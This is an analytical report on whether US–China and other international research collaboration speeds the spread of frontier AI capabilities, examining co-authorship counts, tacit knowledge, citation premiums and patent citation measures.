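# Does international research collaboration speed the spread of frontier AI capabilities?

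## What has to be shown, and the background needed to judge it

International research collaboration is joint work by people at institutions in different countries. In artificial intelligence (AI), it includes co-authored papers, patents with inventors in two countries, company laboratories abroad and, more recently, joint safety tests of AI models. A frontier capability is something only the most advanced AI systems of the day can do, together with the know-how needed to build such a system. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others. Governments disagree about how much joint research contributes to diffusion, and the sharpest disagreement concerns the United States and China.

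In May 2026 members of the US Congress introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act. It would bar researchers from using federal money for joint projects, co-authored papers, data sharing, staff exchanges or shared supervision of students with blacklisted Chinese institutions and individuals, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily that draws on reporting in *Science*. By August the White House was moving towards severe limits of its own, and US scientists were warning that American science would suffer, according to *Scientists say U.S. will suffer if White House bars research with China* (2026), a Xinhua article that relays a Washington Post report.

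### The three links

Joint research speeds the spread of frontier AI capabilities only if it moves know-how across a border (transfer), that know-how matters for building frontier systems (relevance), and the recipient gets it sooner than it otherwise would have (timing).

Any of these steps can fail. A paper may list a foreign co-author who barely spoke to the others, so no know-how was passed on. Researchers may share real know-how about classifying X-ray images that doesn't help a laboratory train large language models. Or a visiting researcher may take home a useful training trick a week before its inventors post it online, so the visit speeds its spread by only a week. A count of co-authored papers is only loose evidence of transfer, and it contains almost no information about timing, which is the hardest part to establish.

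### Counterfactual speed-up

The quantity that matters for timing is the counterfactual speed-up:

speed-up = date of arrival by the earliest other route − date of arrival through the collaboration

Suppose a company laboratory in country A learns in month 0 how to keep very large training runs from failing halfway. A university group in country B works with the company on a joint project and can do the same by month 8. Without the project, the group could have learned the method by month 12 from an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and its documentation, by month 15 by hiring an engineer who knew it, or by month 20 from published papers. The earliest of these is month 12, so the speed-up is 12 − 8 = 4 months. Comparing the project only with reading papers would give 12 months, three times the correct figure.

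If the group has no chips for a large run until month 14, the speed-up in capability is zero. The group still gets the know-how at month 8, but it gets the capability at month 14 with or without the project. If the open-weight model had come out early enough for the group to learn the method from it by month 6, the formula would give −2, meaning that the group would have learned the method two months earlier from the model than from the project.

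Only one of the two dates ever occurs, so researchers have to estimate the other, usually from similar groups that did not collaborate.

### Forms of collaboration and the records they leave

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, where parties agree on goals and pursue them in parallel, from collaboration, where they work jointly. It classes the 2024 Seoul statement on AI, which 27 nations and the EU signed, as coordination. A joint testing exercise by the US and UK AI safety institutes counts as collaboration. A signed statement transfers little know-how, so the question here concerns collaboration.

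| Form | What the partners share | Public record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-authorship | Ideas, code, drafts, months of discussion | Good: names and institutions on the paper |
| Co-invention | Details of a technique that works | Good: inventors' names and addresses on the patent |
| Company laboratory abroad | Daily work, internal tools, training of staff | Partial: only what the company publishes or patents |
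| Visiting students and researchers | Working habits, unpublished results | Patchy: visa totals, CVs, thanks in papers |
| Joint safety testing | Test methods, results, sometimes access to a model | Patchy: an announcement, perhaps a summary |

A count of papers with authors at institutions in different countries can miss important international research. In 2015, a team led by Kaiming He at Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in 1998, introduced deep residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks trainable. Bucknall and colleagues cite this design as a great advance of the frontier. The count would leave out the team's paper because all its authors worked for Microsoft, even though an American company's laboratory in China produced it. The count would also miss whatever the laboratory's staff learned there and took to later employers.

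Joint safety testing is the newest form of collaboration, and records of it are sparse, partly on purpose. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) sorts the information that government AI safety institutes might exchange into three tiers (share by default, decide case by case, share only where trust is strong), because sharing some of it could leak capabilities.

Even in ordinary science, much collaboration goes unrecorded. Laudel interviewed scientists for *What do we measure by co-authorships?* and found that about half of collaborations leave no formal trace and about a third appear only in a paper's acknowledgements. In *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact*, Danús, Dinneen and colleagues (2026) used acknowledgements to map informal ties and found that these ties give scholars support that co-authorship does not capture. Both findings concern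 science in general, and neither shows whether unrecorded contacts pass on more or less know-how than recorded ones.

### What a frontier capability consists of

A frontier system takes computing power, data, algorithms, engineering know-how and people. Collaboration carries some of these much better than others.

Research collaboration transfers little computing power. A partner can lend time on its machines, and Bucknall and colleagues list access to resources among the ways a joint project could help a rival, but research projects don't ship thousands of chips, which the United States restricts directly through export controls. Partners can share datasets, though most of the training data of frontier companies is a trade secret. Algorithms are easy to share, but they also spread through published papers, so a collaboration may give a partner access only slightly sooner. Joint projects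 also bring people together for a time, and some of them later change employers, which is a separate route with its own evidence.

That leaves engineering know-how, such as how to clean training data, keep thousands of chips busy, choose settings, and notice early that a run is going wrong. Working together is a good way to pass this on, but its value depends on the other ingredients. A group can't use it without chips, but those with too few may value it most if it reduces the computing a run needs.

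According to a Brookings article on the geography of AI research, companies have a natural advantage in acquiring large datasets, computing power and talent, which has increased their dominance of the field. If a few companies hold most of the know-how for frontier systems, a joint paper between two universities may contain little of it, even if the researchers worked closely together.

### Tacit knowledge

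The argument that joint work is special depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and passes mainly between people who work together. People can put explicit knowledge, its opposite, into words or symbols and so store, copy and transfer it impersonally, according to a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

The classic study, Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), is about the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. They learned through visits, telephone calls and moves of staff. A member of the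 Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Collins later explained one reason in Physics Today's *Q&A*. People working from a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

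Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, lists five kinds of knowledge that pass by personal contact. Some is concealed, because scientists keep their tricks to themselves or journals lack the space. Some goes unsaid because the expert does not realise that the learner needs it and the learner does not know what to ask. Some has to be pointed out or shown. Experts have some without knowing it, and visitors copy the habit without either side noticing. The last kind is like the ability to speak a native language, which people use without knowing how they do it. Only concealment is a matter of choice, so a policy of publishing everything would still leave the other four kinds to pass by personal contact.

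These studies also give rough estimates, which are rare, of how much time contact saves. One British laboratory found the electrodes for its laser extremely hard to machine, because its source had given it equations and the impression that the shapes had to be very exact. Another British laboratory had successfully used electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one had succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the first laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 by not talking. In a second case, a Moscow group measured how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck, and nobody in the West matched the results for about 20 years. That changed in the summer of 1999, after Moscow and Glasgow physicists had spent weeks in each other's laboratories. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, because weak social ties and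 doubts about the Russian crystals also contributed, so 20 years is an upper limit.

The evidence is mixed on whether tacit knowledge matters less for AI methods, which are mostly software and can be copied perfectly. Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes his attempts to reproduce 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He contacted authors about 50 of the papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. This difference may overstate the effect of contact, because authors who answer questions may also write better papers and, as Raff points out, a reply may have made him try harder. He reproduced 139 of the other 205 papers without any such exchange, so most of those were enough on their own. However, he never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster,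 although he had access to one, and frontier AI depends on large clusters.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 machine-learning papers from 2024 fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements that experts had identified for reproducing them. Published code fills in some of the rest. Papers also leave out dead ends, which collaborators hear about in conversation. These dead ends are expensive. In 24,008 attempts by AI agents at research tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent.

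AI may be weakening this barrier. In *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, built a system of AI agents that recovers details missing from papers. The agents study the code of related papers, run and debug their own attempt, and identify conventions that similar papers share. On 40 recent papers, the system's results were within about 10% of the official ones on average. In the formula, such tools make the date of arrival by other routes earlier, which reduces the speed-up from collaboration by the same amount. However, they need related public code, and little of it exists for the methods that frontier companies keep secret.

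### The two positions

Those who want tighter limits argue that openness gives rivals an advantage. A US House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party claimed in 2024 that joint research moves critical technology and expertise to China "under the guise of academic cooperation", some of it to institutions with defence ties. The underlying argument, as Bucknall and colleagues set it out, is that a country in the lead has more to teach than to learn, so even a project that helps both sides can narrow its lead. This argument is stronger if papers omit much of what a reader needs, because working together passes on the tacit knowledge that publication leaves out.

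*U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, makes the fullest case on the other side. It argues that China now leads in much of science, so the United States loses talent and access to frontier research by closing off collaboration. Americans also lose the early view of Chinese results that joint projects gave them, while Chinese scientists can still read open American papers. More of those Chinese results now appear in Chinese-language journals. China's share of the most cited papers kept rising after joint work with Americans began to shrink, which suggests that the rise did not depend on American collaboration.

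That last argument is weaker than it looks, because China might have risen even faster with the ties intact, and citation counts across all of science are a poor guide to frontier AI. The committee's charge concerns transfer, but a case of transfer does not establish that China would otherwise have had to wait for the same know-how. The two sides are largely arguing about different links. They could also both be right, since a project might speed up a rival by two months and still be worth it for what the other partner learns.

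Many people stand somewhere between. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, argues for selective rather than total decoupling, and the Quincy Institute itself wants security safeguards on joint work. The argument was still live in November 2026, when experts with opposing views set them out in Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*

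### Why the evidence is mostly about the United States and China

The United States and China lead in AI, and their researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, as Bucknall and colleagues note. Politics has disrupted this collaboration, and US–China co-authorship across all fields fell by nearly a fifth between 2017 and 2024. Over the same period, the Quincy Institute found that US–EU co-authorship rose 21%, US–India co-authorship nearly doubled and US–Japan co-authorship stayed flat. When a partnership breaks, researchers can study its effects by comparing the periods before and after. They have much less evidence about steadily growing partnerships, such as that between the United States and India, because these don't offer the same comparison.

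There is little reason to think the Chinese results apply to other countries. How much collaboration speeds the spread depends on how far apart the partners are in capability and on what other ways the recipient has to acquire it, and China has many. Brookings reports that Beijing has produced more AI papers than any other city since 2002 and that, in data up to 2019, it was the largest bridge between Eastern and Western AI research. A country with few AI engineers might gain years from a single joint laboratory, or it might gain nothing because it lacks chips.

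## Counting cross-border AI research

Claims that US–China ties in AI research are growing or collapsing usually rest on counts of joint papers. To make such a count, researchers choose a database, decide which papers are about AI, assign countries to authors, weight each joint paper, and choose a baseline for comparison. Every choice changes the result, and the weighting and baseline can turn a rise into a fall.

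### Choosing a database

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University merges five sources into a collection of more than 280 million articles. According to ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus*, the collection covers only public research and lacks many articles from China-based journals. ETO says Chinese policies have made those articles hard to obtain. The gap probably distorts China's total output more than the number of US–China papers, because a team with American members has good reason to publish in English.

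Counts for recent years are always incomplete because databases take time to add papers. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) counted 9,660 joint US–China AI papers in 2021, slightly below a peak in 2019. Raymond Perrault, who co-chaired the project behind the count, said it was unclear whether the dip was real or due to a lag in the data. ETO found a rise of about 3% from 2020 to 2021, which is consistent with a peak in 2019 if the 2020 count was lower still. Japanese government analysts, using a different database, reportedly found that joint US–China papers in all fields fell 5% in 2021.

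*The Securitization of Science* (2026) points out that co-authorship becomes visible only after a publication lag. A fall in co-authored papers in one year may therefore reflect partnerships that ended, or never started, a year or two earlier.

### Deciding which papers are about AI

Researchers don't agree on what counts as AI research, so their paper counts vary widely. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) used their database's AI label and counted 5.4 million papers from 2000 to 2021. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 1.4 million from 2000 to 2025. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) included only full papers from 13 top conferences and counted 106,622 from 2000 to 2024. One-year totals also differ. Stanford HAI reported 172,000 AI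 journal articles in 2021, while Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* reports 60,000 AI publications worldwide for 2024, using another database.

To identify AI research, ETO trains a model on the titles and abstracts of preprints that carry an AI tag, then uses the model to label everything else. It had no such tags for AI safety, so its staff read 2,806 titles and abstracts and used their own judgement to label them. When two people labelled the same 256 articles, they agreed on 75% of them.

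A count based on a broad label includes many papers far from the frontier, such as those that apply a neural network to crop disease. A count limited to a short list of top conferences comes closer to the frontier but shows little about trends in the rest of the field.

### Assigning countries to authors

Most counts use the location of an author's institution and ignore nationality. A paper by two former classmates from Beijing counts as international if one works in California and the other in China, but as American if both work in California. According to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), researchers from China have long been among the largest contributors to advanced AI research at American companies and universities.

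Some papers have no usable location. In ETO's collection, 28% of distinct organisations have no country attached. Datasets may also list Hong Kong separately from mainland China, in which case a paper by researchers in Hong Kong and neighbouring Shenzhen counts as an international collaboration. AI World, which maps AI research and companies, counts every distinct affiliation on a paper, so a paper by one person with jobs in two countries can count as international.

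AlShebli and colleagues used a stricter rule. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually runs the laboratory, and counted it as a US–China paper only if the last author worked in one of those countries and a co-author worked in the other. Their count excludes a paper with a last author in Britain and co-authors in Boston and Shanghai, while ETO's includes it.

### Whole and fractional counting

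In whole counting, a joint paper adds one to the total for each pair of countries on it, however many authors each country has. ETO's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* gives the example of a paper from New York University, Oxford and Peking University, which counts once for the United States and Britain, once for the United States and China, and once for China and Britain.

Fractional counting gives less weight to a paper on which the two countries' researchers are a small part of the team, or on which one country has nearly all the authors. One way to do it is to list every possible pair of authors and take the share of pairs that cross the border. A paper by one American and one Chinese researcher has a single pair, which crosses, so it counts as 1. A paper by one American and nine Chinese researchers has 45 pairs, of which 9 cross, so it counts as 0.2. In this invented case, the two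 methods disagree about whether collaboration grew:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint papers | 10 | 20 |
| Authors on each | 1 American, 1 Chinese | 1 American, 9 Chinese |
| Whole count | 10 | 20 |
| Fractional count | 10 × 1 = 10 | 20 × 0.2 = 4 |

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern at AI's top conferences. The share of papers with authors in more than one country rose in most subfields, reaching 40% in computer vision in 2020–2024, but the share of co-author pairs in different countries peaked in most subfields in 2010–2014 and then fell. They suspect that worsening US–China relations caused the fall. Bigger teams would also lower the share of pairs if most of the added authors were local, and average team size in one subfield grew from 2.5 to 4.5 over the period. Their lowest figure, 5% of pairs in machine learning, is also their least certain because they found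 papers through permanent identifiers called DOIs, which machine-learning conferences often don't assign.

Whole counting suits measuring how many channels exist between two countries, since a single visitor can carry a technique home. Fractional counting better measures how much of the work the two countries share.

### Choosing a baseline

A total means little without something to compare it with, and even a percentage is ambiguous if its base is unclear. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a Chinese report on AI papers from early 2026, states in its headline that 60% involve more than one institution and that international collaboration makes up 29.9%. The international share of all papers is 29.9% if that figure refers to all papers, but about 18% if it refers only to the multi-institution papers.

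The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence think tank, used several baselines in The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, published in November 2025. It drew on more than 7 million papers about 74 critical technologies, so its results are not about AI alone. By weighted volume, a fractional count, US–China collaboration peaked in 2019 and then declined, though the United States remained China's largest partner. As a share of China's international collaborations, work with Americans went from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter. ASPI also calculated an intensity:

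intensity = weighted joint papers ÷ √(output of country A × output of country B)

On this measure, US–China collaboration has drifted back towards its level in 2005.

The three results aren't equally strong evidence. If China's output quadruples while American output stays the same, the formula's denominator doubles, so joint papers must double to keep the intensity constant. China's share of world output in these technologies rose from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%, so intensity could have fallen a long way even if no American stopped working with a Chinese partner. China's new ties with countries such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia also reduce the American share. The fall in volume since 2019 is harder to explain by such changes, although lopsided teams could account for part of it. ASPI attributes the turn to government policy, noting that it coincided with the China Initiative, a US Justice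 Department programme against economic espionage, but this timing is weak evidence of cause.

### The largest pair, and still below expectation

The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) cites ETO data showing more than 46,000 joint US–China AI papers in a decade. Ellis's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), which draws on a different database, reports that China is the top AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the EU.

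The United States and China also produce more AI research than anyone else, so they would write many papers together even if researchers picked foreign partners at random. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, measured how far the real figures depart from that. They took nearly 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and built a network for each year, in which the link between two countries is the number of papers they wrote together. For each year they then generated 500 random networks. On average, every country in these keeps its real number of partner countries and its real total of joint papers, but chance decides the rest. Each pair of countries gets a score:

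z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

A simplified version of the calculation shows how the pair of countries with the most joint papers can score below zero. If countries paired at random, the expected number of joint papers between A and B would be roughly A's total times B's total, divided by the sum of all countries' totals. Suppose A's total is 400, B's is 300, C's is 100 and the sum is 1,000. The expected number is then 120 for A and B, and 40 for A and C. If A and B actually write 80 papers together and A and C write 60, A and B have more joint papers but fall a third short of expectation, while A and C exceed it by half.

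Gallo and colleagues found that the United States and China have been the world's largest pair since 2008, both in joint papers and in citations of each other's work. Both numbers have climbed since the 1990s, but the expected numbers climbed faster, so the pair's scores for collaboration and citation, which compare actual with expected numbers, fell between 2000 and 2021. In the last five years of that period, the United States had unusually strong ties (a score above 2) with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.

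Gallo and colleagues conclude that the two countries are "holding back" on collaboration, but the score can't be used to infer a motive, because random pairing ignores distance, language and history, which also keep researchers apart. The divergence also began around 2000, long before the restrictions of the late 2010s, so at least its early part must have other causes, possibly including the growth of Chinese universities that never had American ties. A falling score also doesn't mean that collaboration has collapsed. In the probability distribution that generates these random networks, a large link varies by about as much as its average, so a large pair can hardly score below −1, however little its members collaborate. When the team corrected for this spread, the US–China gap became more pronounced.

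Zhang and colleagues describe the same history in four phases: a Western-led network until 2009, China's rise from 2010 to 2016, peak collaboration amid political strain from 2017 to 2021, and "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025. The peak in 2017–2021 need not contradict two decades of divergence, because the volume of collaboration can reach a record while falling further behind what the two countries' size would predict. The last phase is the main addition to the work of Gallo and colleagues, whose data end before the boom in large language models. Zhang and colleagues find that in this phase China publishes the most, while the United States keeps the more influential position in the network.

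### A worked example from one conference

NeurIPS is one of the leading AI conferences, and in 2026 it became the scene of a dispute over US sanctions. The magazine WIRED counted the papers there that had both American and Chinese affiliations:

2024: 134 ÷ 4,497 = 3.0%

2025: 141 ÷ 5,290 = 2.7%

The number of joint papers rose 5%, but the conference grew 18%, so their share of papers fell by about a tenth. The numbers are too small for either change to mean much. If the underlying share had been the same in both years, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three.

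The 2.7% also looks small next to a figure from Li and colleagues, who found that US–China work made up about 12.4% of international collaboration at top AI conferences in 2020–2024. WIRED divided by all papers, including those with no foreign author, while Li and colleagues divided only by international collaborations.

WIRED also looked at whose models researchers used. Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta, appeared in 106 of the papers from 2025 that had authors at Chinese institutions. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 63 papers with authors at American ones. These uses are about as common as joint papers, and researchers can download a model without any contact with the people who built it.

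### Why joint papers get more citations

AlShebli and colleagues compared the citations that US–China papers received in their first two years with those of papers that either country's researchers wrote without the other. They matched the papers by year, team size and last-author institution. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations throughout 2000–2021. For American-led papers, Chinese co-authors made no difference in the first decade but were associated with a significant gain in the last five years. This citation premium was larger in AI than in any of seven other areas of computer science.

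Collaboration may have improved the papers. But stronger researchers may also find foreign partners more easily, which would produce a premium even if the partners added nothing.

Some of the team's own results suggest this kind of selection. AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China had American co-authors on 54% of their later papers, compared with 3% for comparable colleagues in China who had not moved. On average, those who moved also had more experience, output and citations. Joint papers therefore come disproportionately from people who were already doing well. Matching on institution doesn't remove this difference, because a scientist who moved and a weaker colleague may work at the same university.

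The best reply to this objection is a second comparison, among papers with the same last author. The citation premium remained, especially in recent years, so it can't be due only to lasting differences between laboratory heads. It could still be due to differences between projects. If a professor in Shanghai writes ten papers and invites a well-known American to join the two most promising, those two will probably be cited more whatever the American does.

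Joint papers may also attract citations because people in two countries know the authors. AlShebli and colleagues checked for this by excluding citations from the lead author's country. But for an American-led paper, that still counts citations from the Chinese co-author's colleagues in China. Their conference data are more convincing. Joint papers were also more likely to appear at five top AI conferences, whose reviewers don't see authors' names. Having an audience in two countries therefore can't easily explain the whole premium, though it could still be explained by researchers choosing their best projects for collaboration.

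Another result casts doubt on whether the premium measures the transfer of frontier know-how. China's joint papers with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada had more impact than its joint papers with the United States. If Chinese teams gained mainly by learning from the most advanced country, their papers with American partners should have had among the highest impact. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

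Collaboration probably does improve some papers, but this evidence can't show by how much, or whether either side gained a capability sooner.

### What the counts leave out

Databases of papers omit research that companies don't publish, which affects even simple rankings. Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor to NeurIPS in 2025, according to an AI World analysis cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Tsinghua may have produced more good research, or Google may have published less of its own, and a count of papers can't show which.

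Joint papers also don't show which way knowledge flowed. Gallo and colleagues combine citations in both directions, so their measure has the same limit. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) measures each direction separately, for science as a whole. It finds that China tends to cite American research far more than the reverse, and that the United States shows almost no tendency to cite Chinese research. This suggests that more published knowledge moves from the United States to China than back. But citations also depend on prestige and language, and they record what people read, which may differ from what they learn by working together.

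In *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science*, Wu, Esposito and Evans (2024) used a model based on authors' statements about who did what to predict the leaders of nearly 6 million international teams across all fields. In US–China teams, the share of leaders who worked in China rose from about 30% in 2010 to 45% in 2023. If the trend continues, the two countries will have equal numbers of leaders in these teams in 2027 or 2028 across all fields, and before 2030 in AI.

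China still supplies many more supporting members than leaders. Wu and colleagues therefore subtracted its share of supporters from its share of leaders, and on that measure they don't expect parity with the United States until after 2087. That date is a weak forecast because it extends a straight line for six decades, but the imbalance already exists. The imbalance fits the view that Chinese researchers often join American-led projects in junior roles, where they may have the most to learn. As the number of Chinese team leaders grows, it becomes less safe to assume that Chinese researchers are always the ones learning from Americans.

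## Tracing know-how through patents

Joint papers record who worked together, but not whether either side later used what it learned. Patents can provide some evidence of that use. An inventor gets a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works, and each patent lists earlier patents on related technology. If a patent from Shenzhen cites one from Seattle, the Seattle invention may have contributed to the Shenzhen one. Patent databases include the date and place of both, so researchers can trace millions of such links over decades.

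### What a citation records

*Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) tested whether inventors draw more on work done nearby, using a method that later studies adapted. Inventors in a region full of chip companies will cite local chip patents simply because most chip patents come from there, so the study compared the locations of patents that cited an invention with those of control patents in similar technology that didn't. If 30% of the citing patents and 20% of the controls come from the same state as the cited invention, the extra 10 percentage points suggest that knowledge travels more easily within the state. The study found such an excess within countries, states and especially metropolitan areas, and it faded over time.

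The result depends on how well the control patents match. Two patents in the same broad class may have little in common, so an apparent local flow of knowledge may only reflect a local speciality. Thompson and Fox-Kean proposed closer matches in 2005, and *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* tries several in a study of US patents from 1976 to 2015.

A more serious problem is that patent examiners add many of the citations, so an inventor may never have heard of a cited patent. Han, Jiang and Mei (2020) explain in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* that examiners in both the United States and China have to search foreign as well as domestic patents. The US patent office also directs searchers to machine translations of Chinese patents. Better search tools can therefore raise cross-border citation even if inventors learn nothing more from abroad.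 Examiners may also find domestic patents more easily, which would make citations understate what inventors learned from foreign ones.

### Finding the AI patents

Neither the US nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI. The US office built a dataset of AI patents by training a model on hand-labelled examples, but the model makes many mistakes. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same labels to train a better model. They took PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on patent text, trained it further on 80% of the labelled examples and tested it on the rest.

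Precision is the share of patents flagged as AI that really are AI. Recall is the share of real AI patents that the model flags. The last two columns show what each model's rates would mean for 1,000 real AI patents:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Found | Wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US patent office | 40.5% | 37.5% | 375 | about 551 |
| Fang and colleagues | 97.0% | 91.3% | 913 | about 28 |

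The new model identified 876,668 AI patents granted by the US patent office from 1976 to 2023, and 651,630 granted by the Chinese office from 2010 to 2023. In 2023, China granted 183,302 AI patents and the United States granted 48,197. AI patents made up about a fifth of all patents in each country that year, so the category is very broad and most of it is far from the frontier.

The 97% precision is probably too high for fields where AI patents are rare. About one in five test examples was an AI patent, and the model wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the others. If only 5% of the patents in a field were AI patents, the same error rates would give a precision of about 87%.

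Fang and colleagues had no hand-labelled Chinese patents, so they checked the Chinese results indirectly, using English versions of the abstracts and claims. The Chinese patents that the model flagged share more vocabulary with US AI patents, and cite them more, than other Chinese patents do. This is reassuring, but a model trained on American patents may be best at recognising Chinese inventions that resemble American ones. Patents for those inventions probably cite American work more than the average Chinese AI patent does, so favouring them would exaggerate China's reliance on the United States.

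### Relative citation propensity

China's patent stock has grown so fast that raw citation counts are hard to compare over time. Fang and colleagues therefore use a measure from Han and colleagues that adjusts for the number of patents available to cite. For Chinese AI patents in a given year:

p = (citations to US patents ÷ US patent stock) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patent stock)

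Each stock includes every patent granted before that year, whether or not it concerns AI. If p = 1, Chinese AI patents cite the average US patent as often as the average Chinese one. They cite the average Chinese patent more often if p is below 1, and the average US patent more often if p is above 1. Swapping the countries gives the propensity of US AI patents to cite Chinese patents.

With invented numbers:

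| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations to US patents | 600 | 800 |
| US patent stock | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Citations to Chinese patents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chinese patent stock | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| p | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 ÷ 0.33 = 0.6 |

The Chinese patents would have needed 1,500 citations to US patents to reach p = 1 in Year 1. Between the two years, the American share of citations falls from 37.5% to about 29%, but p rises because the Chinese stock triples while citations to it only double. Without the adjustment, the growth in Chinese patenting would look like a loss of interest in American technology.

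However, it can mislead if the boom includes many worthless patents. Suppose companies filed 3,000 of the Chinese patents in Year 2 only to collect subsidies, and nobody has reason to cite them. Without them, p would be 0.2 ÷ 0.67 = 0.3, lower than in Year 1. Fang and colleagues found that investors value AI patents more highly than other patents in both countries, which suggests that many Chinese ones are useful. But this evidence covers only publicly listed companies.

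### Rising citation, but lopsided

Fang and colleagues found that US and Chinese patents have increasingly cited each other since about 2005, in AI and in other technologies. Chinese AI patents cite US patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while US AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other US patents do. In a later summary, they call this pattern "integration without symmetry". The imbalance is greatest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

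Worthless Chinese patents would exaggerate the imbalance by raising China's propensity to cite the United States and lowering the American propensity to cite China. The American propensity rose despite any such effect, so the evidence for growing American use of Chinese patents is stronger than the evidence for growing Chinese use of American ones.

*Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents granted worldwide from 2010 to 2023, gives totals that allow a rough check. It counts citations to AI patents, while Fang and colleagues count citations from them. Chinese patents cited American AI patents 137,950 times, and American patents cited Chinese ones 26,331 times. Putting the study's totals into the formula, with each country's AI patents for the whole period as its stock, gives:

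| Partner | Partner's propensity to cite US AI patents | US propensity to cite partner's AI patents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| EU | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| South Korea | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Japan | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Worthless patents can't explain the gap between the United States and China. About 37% of Chinese AI patents and 15% of American ones had no citations, but removing these from the stocks changes China's row only to about 0.47 and 0.02. China's reliance on American patents is close to the EU's, so it isn't a sign of unusual access to American laboratories. American patents, however, cite Chinese ones unusually rarely. This may be partly because of language and partly because many Chinese patents are recent and have had less time to collect citations.

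Another problem is that Fang and colleagues count every patent granted by the Chinese office as Chinese, whoever owns it. Microsoft ranks third among holders of Chinese patents in natural language processing, IBM sixth and Google seventh. If Microsoft cites one of its own US patents in a Chinese filing, the formula counts this as Chinese reliance on American technology. *Owning the Intelligence* reduces the problem by assigning patents to the applicant's country, but an American company's Chinese subsidiary still counts as Chinese.

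*China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), summarises the work of Fang and colleagues by saying that China "still learns more from America". The imbalance in citations is well supported, but not all of these citations are evidence of learning, because some come from patent examiners or from American companies citing themselves.

### Integration and dependence

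Han and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to all technologies from 2000 to 2019. They separated two things that people often run together. Integration is how much the two countries cite each other, and it rises with the average of the two propensities. Dependence is how much more China cites the United States than the reverse, and it rises with the difference between them. An invented example shows that the two can move in opposite directions:

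| | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's propensity to cite the US | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| US propensity to cite China | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average (integration) | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Difference (dependence) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The real figures followed a similar path. Integration grew steadily from 2000, with signs of a reversal from 2018. China's dependence on the United States rose until 2009 and then fell.

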